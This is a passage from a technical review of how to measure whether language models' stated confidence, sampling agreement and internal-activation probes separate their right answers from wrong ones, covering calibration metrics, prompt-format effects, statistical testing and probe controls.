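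Gemini's reports matched its correctness on 91% of questions, the highest share of the three large models. But it answered 93% of questions correctly, so it could have matched on 93% by always claiming to know. Its published rates imply that it claimed to know 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which is why its score is low. The score removes the effect of a general tendency to say "yes", but it doesn't adjust for task difficulty as the M-ratio does.

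Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The measure divides the mutual information between correctness and binned confidence by the entropy of correctness. It is 0 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when confidence perfectly separates right from wrong answers. In the 1,000-question example, model A gets 0.30 and model B gets 0. Like resolution, the measure gives model C the same value as model A.

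Cacioli applied it to length-adjusted token-probability confidence in four open models. On 5,000 trivia questions, the share was 0.300 for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 0.263 for its instruction-tuned version, 0.206 for Mistral-7B and 0.151 for Gemma-2-9B. Every model's share was lowest in science and technology. Keeping only the more confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy by 26 points for the Llama base model and 17 points for Gemma.

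Scoring errors can make a model look ignorant even when its confidence was right. An earlier version of the work found that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but that result came largely from the automatic scorer, which missed 53% of one model's right answers because they appeared inside longer sentences. With corrected scoring, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was zero on a second dataset. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used the uncorrected scorer and ranked Mistral best of three models at separating right from wrong answers, so that ranking is no longer reliable.

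Cacioli's share works for any kind of question, but unlike the M-ratio it includes no estimate of what the model could have achieved. A low share can come from readout failure, real ignorance or questions of nearly equal difficulty.

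## How much the stated number itself reveals

Many evaluators see only a model's text, so they can't look for readout failure in its activations. They can still ask for confidence in several ways and repeat a question to see whether the answers agree. If any of these measures separates right answers from wrong ones, the model has some usable information about its own correctness. If none does, the model may be ignorant, or it may have information that these methods failed to bring out.

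### Three ways to ask the same model

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) audited five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, one base and four instruction-tuned. The researchers pre-registered the audit, committing to their hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results.

Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets. Two came from PopQA (facts about popular and obscure subjects), one from SimpleQA (difficult short-answer facts), one from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and two from MATH (easier and harder competition problems). That makes 15,000 answers in total. The researchers asked for confidence in three formats:

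- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 2 and a pass earns 0

Under these rules, an answer with chance $p$ of being right scores $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so answering gains points on average only when $p$ is above two thirds.

If all three formats reflected the same estimate, they would rank the answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They set the pass mark at 0.60, and every pair of formats scored well below it.

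| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and choice to answer | −0.069 |
| Label and choice to answer | 0.247 |

The stated numbers hardly varied, and 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or above. When the model had the option to pass, it did so in 26.8% of those cases, although an answer with a 90% chance of being right would earn 0.7 points on average.

Such a crowded scale limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose a model gives high numbers to 87.5% of its answers and passes on 27% of questions. If all the high numbers count as ties, the correlation would be only 0.62 even if the model passed on every question with a low number. The required correlation was therefore hard to reach for that pair of formats. But crowding can't explain why the correlation was slightly negative.

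### Low calibration error with little information

Ghosh and colleagues then compared stated confidence with two other measures on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. For stated confidence, they converted the five labels to probabilities and recalibrated them separately for each combination of model and question set. The other two measures were sampling agreement over ten attempts and a probe. The probe's results are harder to interpret because a classifier that saw only the words of the question often did as well as the probe.

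| | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but only half the resolution of sampling agreement. At 28% accuracy, the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.202. Stated confidence removed about 16% of it, and sampling agreement removed 31%. This difference in resolution outweighed the calibration errors, so sampling agreement had the best Brier score.

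Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE to confidence values that cluster near the overall accuracy. Recalibration can cause this clustering because it matches each label's confidence to its accuracy. If "certain" answers are right barely more often than "mostly guessing" ones, both labels end up with values close to the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied these questions, recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 50%. Like a constant forecast, such confidence values could have a low ECE without identifying the right answers.

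Even a resolution of 0.032 may overstate what the labels contributed. Suppose half the questions came from combinations with 10% accuracy and half from combinations with 46%. Giving every question the accuracy of its combination would produce a resolution of $0.18^2 = 0.032$ without any information about individual questions. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar effect in the correlation between stated confidence and the probe, which rose from 0.086 before recalibration to 0.83 afterwards, mostly because some combinations were harder than others.

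Recalibration also affects how often a model seems too modest. In 86 of the 842 cases, recalibrated stated confidence was below 50% while sampling agreement was above it. The reverse happened in only nine cases, but it had little chance to occur because recalibrated confidence almost never exceeded 50%. When Ghosh and colleagues averaged the differences between the two measures instead of using a 50% cutoff, the result was close to zero.

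The audit covers only one family of small models, so its results may not hold for larger ones. It also compared one stated label with ten attempts at the question, which took about ten times as much compute.

### Changing the scale or the format

Larger models also tend to reuse a few confidence numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

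They then changed the scale while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. To measure discrimination, they counted reports above a threshold, such as 90% of the way up the scale, as high confidence and calculated

$$z(\text{share of right answers with high confidence}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers with high confidence})$$

where $z$ is the same conversion as in the formula for $d'$. Averaged over the six models and Llama-3-8B, the result was 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 5, 1.59 on a scale from 0 to 20, and 1.51 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. For GPT-5.2, moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised it by 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.14.

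Unusual scales made discrimination worse. When the lowest permitted number was 60, GPT-5.2's discrimination score fell from 1.84 to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave numbers clearly outside the range for 21% of its answers.

These effects may come partly from the threshold. A report of 95 is 95% of the way up the usual scale but only 87.5% of the way up a scale from 60 to 100, so the same number counts as high confidence on one and low on the other. AUROC is calculated across every threshold, so it would avoid this problem. Dai and Wang also give M-ratios, but they calculate both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from confidence and correctness, which Cacioli warned against.

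Asking for more than one number can have a larger effect. Wang and colleagues, who compared a single number with two guesses and with a full distribution over the possible answers, found these AUROCs on multiple-choice questions:

| Model | One number | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.680 |
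| Qwen3-4B | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.670 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed between 71% and 72% in all three formats. An evaluator who asked only for one number would have substantially underestimated how well the model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But some of the improvement may come from the extra work of listing the alternatives before stating a probability, which can produce information that the model didn't have when it chose its answer.

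Token-probability confidence also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They measured the probability of the same answer in different contexts, keeping its stated confidence and correctness label fixed. Token-probability confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, better than the first figure and worse than the second. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context reversed which measure did better, by more than sampling error could explain.

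Most of the change came from the instruction. A chat model may respond to a bare question with a full sentence, which would give a short answer a low probability whether or not it is right. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When the model only had to give a letter, the average change in AUROC was 0.043, and which measure did better never changed.

A low AUROC from one prompt may therefore reflect the format in which it asks for confidence. An evaluator can test this by keeping the answers fixed, asking for confidence in several formats, and comparing all the measures on the same questions. If one format gives an AUROC of 0.76 and another gives 0.65, the lower figure can't be evidence of ignorance.

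### More attempts at the same question

Repeated attempts provide two measures at once, because the evaluator can average the stated numbers as well as count how often the answers agree. Del and colleagues did both with three open reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, on 17 sets of questions. They scored the most frequent answer and averaged the stated confidence of the attempts that gave it. They also tested a combined measure, the plain average of stated confidence and sampling agreement. The AUROCs were:

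| Measure | Attempts | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Sampling agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Sampling agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

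With the same number of attempts, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than sampling agreement in all three subject areas. The Qwen2.5 audit, which seems to contradict this, compared ten attempts with a single report. In a similarly uneven comparison, Del and colleagues also found that agreement among eight attempts had a higher AUROC than one stated number in every subject area. Sampling agreement does poorly with two attempts because it can only be 50% or 100%, which leaves most answers tied.

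The combined measure did better with two attempts than either measure alone did with eight. So each measure must contain information the other lacks, and the AUROC of either one understates what an evaluator can learn from the model's outputs.

The wording of the request also mattered. In one test, the model read a finished chain of reasoning and rated its confidence in the answer. On the same mathematics chains, ratings from three versions of the instruction had AUROCs of 0.676, 0.704 and 0.738.

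### Does instability rule out an internal probability?

A skeptic could argue from these results that the model contains no definite probability that its answer is right. If it did, asking for that probability in different ways should produce similar numbers. When the numbers differ, the model may be making up a new one for each request.

The confidence a model states can depend on the wording of the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia question to which a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under ten wordings, but stated 100% confidence under five and 0% under the other five. That was an extreme case. Across the paper's main tests, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points when only the prompt for the answer changed, and 8.7 points when the request for confidence changed.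 Verbal labels were the least consistent with the other formats for expressing confidence, and models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones.

The audit's three correlations provide a sharper test of whether the formats share a single estimate. If every format reports the same estimate plus its own independent noise, each correlation is the product of two numbers, one for each format. Multiplying all three correlations then gives a square, which can't be negative. The audit's correlations multiply to −0.002. Strictly, this rule holds for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, but the negative sign still fits poorly with a single shared estimate.

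The correlations may also be low because they appear to combine all five models and six question sets. If one model writes higher numbers than another but also passes more often, this lowers the overall correlation even if the formats agree within each model. Separate correlations for each model and question set would show whether this happened.

Larger models seem to state their confidence more consistently. In *Look It Up* (2025), a study of web search by language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave highly consistent confidence scores on 100 questions across varied prompts. The audit's test was probably harder, because it compared a number with labels and with a choice to pass. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many responses to infer a model's underlying belief about an event. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the inferred belief's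 predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary of that belief.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the components of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, that most affected its stated confidence. Six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same under three rewordings of the request. This overlap doesn't show that the components carry information about correctness, because the same components could produce the same overconfidence every time.

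The skeptic also assumes that useful information must be a single stable probability. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's built-in probabilities concern the next token, which is different from how strongly it believes a statement. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests that a model's beliefs, where it has any, come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If so, different requests could draw on different heuristics, and several of these might help predict whether an answer is right.

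Instability is therefore good evidence against the explanation that a model has a single accurate estimate and merely reports it on the wrong scale. That explanation now looks unlikely for the small Qwen2.5 models. Instability is much weaker evidence of ignorance, since sampling agreement separated right from wrong answers in those models. Stability wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model could write 95% every time whether or not it knew the answer.

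### Ties and bins

When a model states only a few different confidence levels, its AUROC can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Suppose a model states 100% confidence for 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and 90% confidence for the rest. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has higher confidence 27% of the time, the wrong one 7% of the time, and they tie 66% of the time. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUROC of 0.60. Counting ties as full successes would give 0.93, and counting them as failures would give 0.27.

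The share of ties is useful to report alongside the AUROC. In this example, the right answer has the higher confidence in 79% of untied pairs. The model's confidence is informative when it varies, but it rarely varies, so a finer scale or several attempts might help.

ECE has a different problem, which is that chance alone makes it larger. If a bin contains $n_b$ answers and its confidence exactly matches its true accuracy $a$, the measured gap still averages about

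$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n_b}}$$

ECE uses absolute values, so these chance gaps don't cancel out across bins. For a perfectly calibrated model whose answers are spread evenly over ten bins, the average ECE is about 0.10 with 100 answers, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the size of this error can differ between models and proposes subtracting an estimate of it.

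Expected calibration error (ECE) also tends to be lower when confidence values cluster. With the audit's 842 questions, a perfectly calibrated measure would have an average ECE of about 0.034 if its values were spread evenly over ten bins, but only 0.012 if they all fell in one. Stated confidence could therefore have a lower ECE than sampling agreement partly because its values fell in fewer bins. The ten-bin ECEs for stated confidence and the probe, 0.033 and 0.034, are too close to rank the two.

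Using fewer bins reduces the chance error but lets real errors within a bin cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that ECE can be higher or lower than the true calibration error, depending on the sample size and the number of bins. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a best number of bins that grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so it only doubles when there are eight times as many answers.

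Bin edges matter most when stated confidences cluster. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins containing equal numbers of answers. The models they tested used only 15 to 28 different numbers, so an evaluator could avoid choosing edges by giving each number its own bin and merging the rare ones.

### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

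The bootstrap estimates sampling error by resampling the test questions many times. To compare stated confidence with sampling agreement, the evaluator draws as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, and keeps each question's attempts and confidence values together. The evaluator then calculates the AUROC of each measure and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences is a 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC.

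Resampling individual attempts instead of whole questions would make the interval too narrow. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 questions, and correctness has a correlation of 0.5 between any two attempts at the same question. The 1,000 attempts then measure accuracy only about as precisely as 182 independent answers. Del and colleagues resampled the attempts but kept the questions fixed, so their intervals reflect variation between attempts but not the effect of choosing different questions.

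The bootstrap needs extra care with ECE because resampling adds chance gaps between confidence and accuracy to those already in the data. On a larger set of questions, Ghosh and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.061, which extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) offers an alternative to the bootstrap for a version of ECE that squares the gaps.

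The evaluator can test whether confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones by repeatedly shuffling the correctness labels, as in the check for resolution, and recalculating the AUROC each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test automatically accounts for ties in confidence. Shuffling the labels only within each subject tests whether confidence does more than distinguish easy subjects from hard ones.

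The number of questions determines how small an effect such a test can detect. With $N$ questions, one answer to each, accuracy $\bar a$ and no ties, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{12\,N\,\bar a(1-\bar a)}}$$

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting an AUROC of 0.55 at 60% accuracy therefore requires

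$$N = \frac{2.8^2}{12 \times 0.24 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

At 90% accuracy, wrong answers are scarcer, so the requirement rises to about 2,900 questions. Detecting an AUROC of 0.60 takes about 270 questions at 60% accuracy.

The audit had 100 test questions for each combination of model and question set, too few to detect weak discrimination within any one combination. With 100 questions at 60% accuracy, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.059, so uninformative confidence would often produce an AUROC anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62. With 1,090 questions, a measured AUROC of 0.50 has an interval from about 0.465 to 0.535, so an evaluator could rule out an AUROC of 0.55 for the format tested, though not for others.

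Testing several formats and reporting the best one also tends to inflate the measured AUROC. If six formats all produce uninformative confidence, each has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but the best of them will average about 0.52 on 1,090 questions and 0.57 on 100. The evaluator should therefore choose the format on one set of questions and measure its AUROC on another.

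## Looking for a better estimate inside the model

An evaluator who has a model's weights can record the model's activations and train a probe on them to predict whether each answer is right. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, the activations may contain information the stated confidence lacks. But the probe learns from an answer key the model never had, so the probe's success could have other causes.

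### How to build a correctness probe

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B further trained on forecasting.

1. Collect answers. The forecaster answered about 52,000 questions about news events, such as where a court hearing would take place. Most prompts included summaries of news articles.
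2. Label them. A second language model compared each answer with the known outcome. It could accept "the FBI" for "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which exact matching would reject.
3. Record activations. The researchers ran each prompt and the forecaster's reasoning through the model again. Each of its 36 layers produces a list of about 4,000 numbers for every token.
4. Choose where to read. They tried every layer and seven stopping points in the reasoning. They also tried three ways of combining the tokens up to that point into one list $\mathbf{a}$ of fixed length: a plain average, an average with learned weights, and a summary of which activations vary together.
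5. Fit the probe. A training program looks for weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that give the best log score on the labeled answers. The researchers set aside 10% of the questions to decide when to stop.
6. Test on new questions. The test used 302 questions with ten answers each.

The probe's estimate of the chance that an answer is right is

$$\hat p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b)$$

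where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, as in temperature scaling. The forecaster itself doesn't change.

All answers to one question have to stay in the same part of the data, because otherwise the probe can score well by memorizing each question's label. Step 4 chooses among 756 candidates (36 layers, seven stopping points and three ways of combining tokens), so it needs a separate set of questions, as does the choice among confidence formats. Sarfati and colleagues seem to have picked the forecaster's probe using test results, so its scores may be slightly too high. They used separate validation questions for two later models.

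### What the comparison can reveal

Suppose an evaluator scores the probe and the stated confidence on the same answers. If the two have the same AUROC but the probe has a lower ECE, the stated confidence is probably on the wrong scale, since it ranks the answers as well as the probe does. If the probe has a higher AUROC, that suggests a readout failure.

If both AUROCs are near 0.5, the result is consistent with ignorance but doesn't prove it. The probe may have used the wrong layer, had too few labeled answers, or needed a more complex formula than a weighted sum.

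The ECE comparison favors the probe. The probe is fitted to answers labeled right or wrong, so it learns how often the model is right, and that alone makes it nearly calibrated on similar questions. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to recalibrate the model's stated confidence on the same labeled answers.

Equal AUROCs can also mislead, because two measures can be equally good while making different mistakes. If two measures each had an AUROC of about 0.76, and their errors were independent and followed bell curves, the best combination would have an AUROC of about 0.84. The evaluator should therefore also fit a readout that uses both measures, and check whether it beats the stated confidence alone.

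### The forecaster and two other models

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. For each model, they trained probes on 11,835 answers and tested them on 2,960 others.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
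| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The forecaster's stated confidence seems to be wrongly scaled. It was close to the forecaster's accuracy below 50% and too high above that. Answers given about 75% confidence were right 44% of the time, and those given about 93% were right 70% of the time. Accuracy still rose with confidence, so a correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence should remove much of the error. The probe was compared with the raw stated confidence, which might have matched the probe after a simple recalibration.

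Another experiment on the same forecaster fits this reading. The researchers removed one news article from a prompt, or inserted a false one, and measured how far the stated probability and a similar probe's estimate moved. Across 1,792 such changes, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57, and their directions matched in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than five points but changed the written reasoning no more than chance variation would. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of these. The stated probability and the probe's estimate may both depend on one internal estimate, though they could also respond separately to the changed prompt.

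On news from other sources, the forecaster's stated confidence had a ranking problem as well as a scale problem. Its AUROC fell to 0.587 on questions from the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The probe's ECE on those questions was lower than that of the stated confidence, 0.140 against 0.178, but three times as high as on the original test. On sports questions, the probe's ECE was 0.064 and the stated confidence's was 0.089.

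For the two GLM models, the probes also had higher AUROCs, which suggests a readout failure. The researchers cut off each text before the final answer so that a probe couldn't judge the answer from its wording. But GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer earlier in its reasoning, and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote down a probability there. After the researchers removed these cases, the AUROC of GLM-4.5-Air's probe was still higher by 0.110, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. GLM-4.7-Flash had only 423 usable answers left, and its probe's AUROC was higher by 0.055, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so the evidence for a readout failure in that model is weak.

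A test on mathematics included the fairer comparison with recalibrated confidence. The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 problems and tested them on 580 answers to AIME and AMC competition problems. For Qwen3-8B without further training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token-probability confidence. For a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, and the best other measure had 0.865. But in that version, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 compared with 0.143.

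### Forcing an answer before any reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues got a different kind of evidence about ignorance from a larger forecaster in the same family, with 32 billion parameters. They inserted an empty reasoning section and the marker that opens the answer, so the model had to answer at once. They also listed its eight most probable answers.

The model's forecast was mostly fixed before it began reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its most frequent answer after reasoning on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Its average stated confidence on each question hardly changed either, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between answering immediately and answering after reasoning.

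When the immediate answer was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from the candidates. The researchers describe the confident errors among these cases as genuine ignorance. A right answer could still have been further down the list, but reasoning corrected only 4% of the wrong answers and led to the same wrong answer in 72% of cases.

This is ignorance of the facts, but the model's probabilities still helped to identify wrong answers. The researchers divided the questions into three equal groups by how widely the probability was spread over the candidates. Immediate answers were right 54% of the time in the group with the least spread, 35% in the middle group and 9% in the group with the most. Using only these groups to predict which answers were right would give an AUROC of about 0.73.

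### Before and after the answer

Linear probes of five open models, with about 7 to 32 billion parameters, show a readout failure on a wider range of questions. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked each model how likely it was to solve a problem, let it answer, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The probes used the activations from both requests for confidence.

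After the model answered, the probes had higher AUROCs than its stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics. Their ECEs were lower by 0.17, 0.18 and 0.06. Part of the reduction in ECE may only be due to the probes learning base rates, because Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. Base rates can't explain the gains in AUROC in the same way.

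Probes that read the model's activations after the answer did better than probes that read them before it, but the later probes can't be used until the model finishes answering. Kale therefore trained a third predictor to reproduce the after-answer probe's estimate using only the activations from before the answer. Kale calls this future confidence distillation.

| Questions | Probe before answering | Distilled predictor | Probe after answering |
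|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictor closed more than half of the gap between the average AUROCs in each row. It had no access to the answer, so it must have used information that was available before answering and that the first probe had missed. One likely reason is that an estimate such as 80% is a less noisy training target than a single right or wrong outcome. The first probe's AUROC therefore understated how much information the activations contained, and a score of 0.5 could do the same.

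### Detecting an error without predicting failure

A probe can detect a problem almost perfectly and still not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four models multi-step arithmetic and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. They tested one of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

Linear probes separated the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model. The same probes predicted which errors would make the final answer wrong with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave extreme values, and answers with very high confidence were wrong about as often as answers with very low confidence.

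The detection result held up under two controls. Keeping all versions of a problem together in either the training set or the test set changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. The researchers also trained the probe on four kinds of error, such as a result ten times too large, and tested it on a fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever kind they held out, so the probe hadn't just learned what one kind of error looks like.

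The chance-level result is less informative, partly because Goel and colleagues trained these probes to detect the planted error. A probe trained on final correctness might have predicted failure. There were also few failures to predict, since Qwen3-4B solved only about 25 of 86 problems without the planted error and at most that many could fail because of it. Even with 25 failures, a 95% interval would extend about 0.14 on either side of the measured AUROC.

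"Knowing" here means that the activations indicate that a number in the prompt is wrong. This would count as a readout failure of confidence only if the activations also contained an estimate of whether the model's own answer is right.

### Does the probe only recognize hard questions?

The forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when an article in the prompt contained the answer, and on 26% to 33% when none did. A probe could therefore get a good AUROC by recognizing which prompts contained the answer, which anyone could do by reading the articles. Probes that used only the activations at the end of the prompt already had AUROCs of about 0.76. All ten attempts at a question are identical at that point, so these probes can only rank questions, not attempts at the same question.

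In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the question text alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They trained a classifier to make this prediction for Llama-3-8B, using a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and without access to Llama's activations. They compared the classifier with a probe on two sets of factual questions, first with the same subjects in training and test and then with different ones.

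| Test | AUROC from question text | AUROC from probe |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Explain, same subjects | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 |

On ParaRel with familiar subjects, a classifier using only the question could achieve most of the probe's apparent success. Llama was right about nearly everything in some subjects and wrong about nearly everything in others, so the classifier could do well by recognizing the subject. Both predictors got much worse on new subjects, but the probe still did better than the classifier in all four tests.

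Seo and colleagues subtract the first AUROC from the second and treat the difference as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The difference is only a rough guide, because AUROCs aren't additive and a good text classifier leaves little room for improvement. The small encoder may also miss features of the question that a larger model would detect, such as how famous a person is. If so, some of the difference would still come from the question.

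A better control compares a predictor that uses only the question's features with one that also uses the activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Adding the activations to a baseline of question features and token probabilities raised AUROC by about 0.05. An earlier attempt failed because the probe received 24,576 activations alongside a few surface features and put almost no weight on those features. Compressing the activations first fixed this.

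That work also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. On 73 pairs, the AUROC was 0.740 (interval 0.636 to 0.831), while the baseline picked the right answer in 52% of pairs. But in 78% of the pairs in a second set, the right answer came later in the text than the wrong one, and the probe's signal followed this timing. Evaluators who compare attempts at one question therefore also have to control for length and timing.

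The words of a question seem to explain a probe's success better at early layers than at later ones. In the Qwen2.5 audit, Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, and found the first layer at which each probe worked. In nine of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, a classifier based on the question's words did at least as well as the probe at that layer. The probe at its best layer beat the classifier in all 11, though picking the best of 21 depths favors the probe. On school arithmetic, the probe beat the classifier at the first working layer in all four combinations.

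Dates can create the same problem. If a test mixes easy old facts with events after the model's training data ends, a probe can do well by recognizing questions about recent years. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) deals with this by adding obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, then testing the probe on older facts only. Its baseline uses the question's year, subject, length and keywords.

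Difficulty is arguably part of what a model should know about itself, because how hard a question is depends on the model. The text classifier learned Llama's weak subjects from Llama's own mistakes, and a model that stated lower confidence in its weak subjects would help its users. A probe that can't beat the text classifier may still make useful predictions, but they give no reason to think the model has information about individual answers beyond what the question reveals.

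### Labels, overtraining and new topics

A powerful probe can learn to check the answers itself, as in the multiplication example. A common control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. Sarfati and colleagues did this and also gave the probe activations from the wrong answers' rows, and both versions scored near chance. These results rule out some procedural errors, such as labels leaking into the test. The random-label control can't show whether a probe trained on real labels has learned facts about the subject, because random labels contain no such facts.

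Limiting the probe's power addresses that concern more directly. Kale found that linear probes had lower ECEs than small neural networks trained on the same data. On factual questions, after the model had answered, the linear probe's ECE was 0.104, compared with 0.331 or more for the neural networks. The networks' extra flexibility therefore wasn't necessary, and with 600 training examples they mostly overfitted.

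Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, retrained an entire language model to judge answers. The retrained model's AUROC was 0.161 higher than that of confidence stated by a model trained to report it, and 0.078 higher on new kinds of questions. This is a strong result for anyone who wants an external monitor, but weaker evidence of a readout failure, because retraining billions of parameters can create abilities the original model didn't have. Long training also made the retrained model worse on new questions, where its Brier score rose from 0.184 to 0.258 while its score on the training questions kept improving.

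Only a test on other topics can show whether a probe has learned something general. Kale's distilled predictors worked on new question sets within the same domain, such as a third set of factual questions after training on two others. When moved to a different domain, such as from factual questions to mathematics, they didn't consistently beat ordinary probes. A probe that fails on a new topic may have learned only the old topic's patterns. The model may also represent correctness differently in each topic, so the failure doesn't show that the new topic's activations lack the information. Training another probe on labeled answers from the new topic would help separate these explanations.

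### When does a decodable signal count as a belief?

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge. "Readout failure", as defined earlier, is a weaker claim, since it requires only that an allowed readout can predict correctness from the activations. Someone can use a thermometer to predict whether water will freeze, but the thermometer has no beliefs. Claiming that a model knows or believes something requires a further argument.

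*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal signal as a belief that a sentence is true. A signal can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

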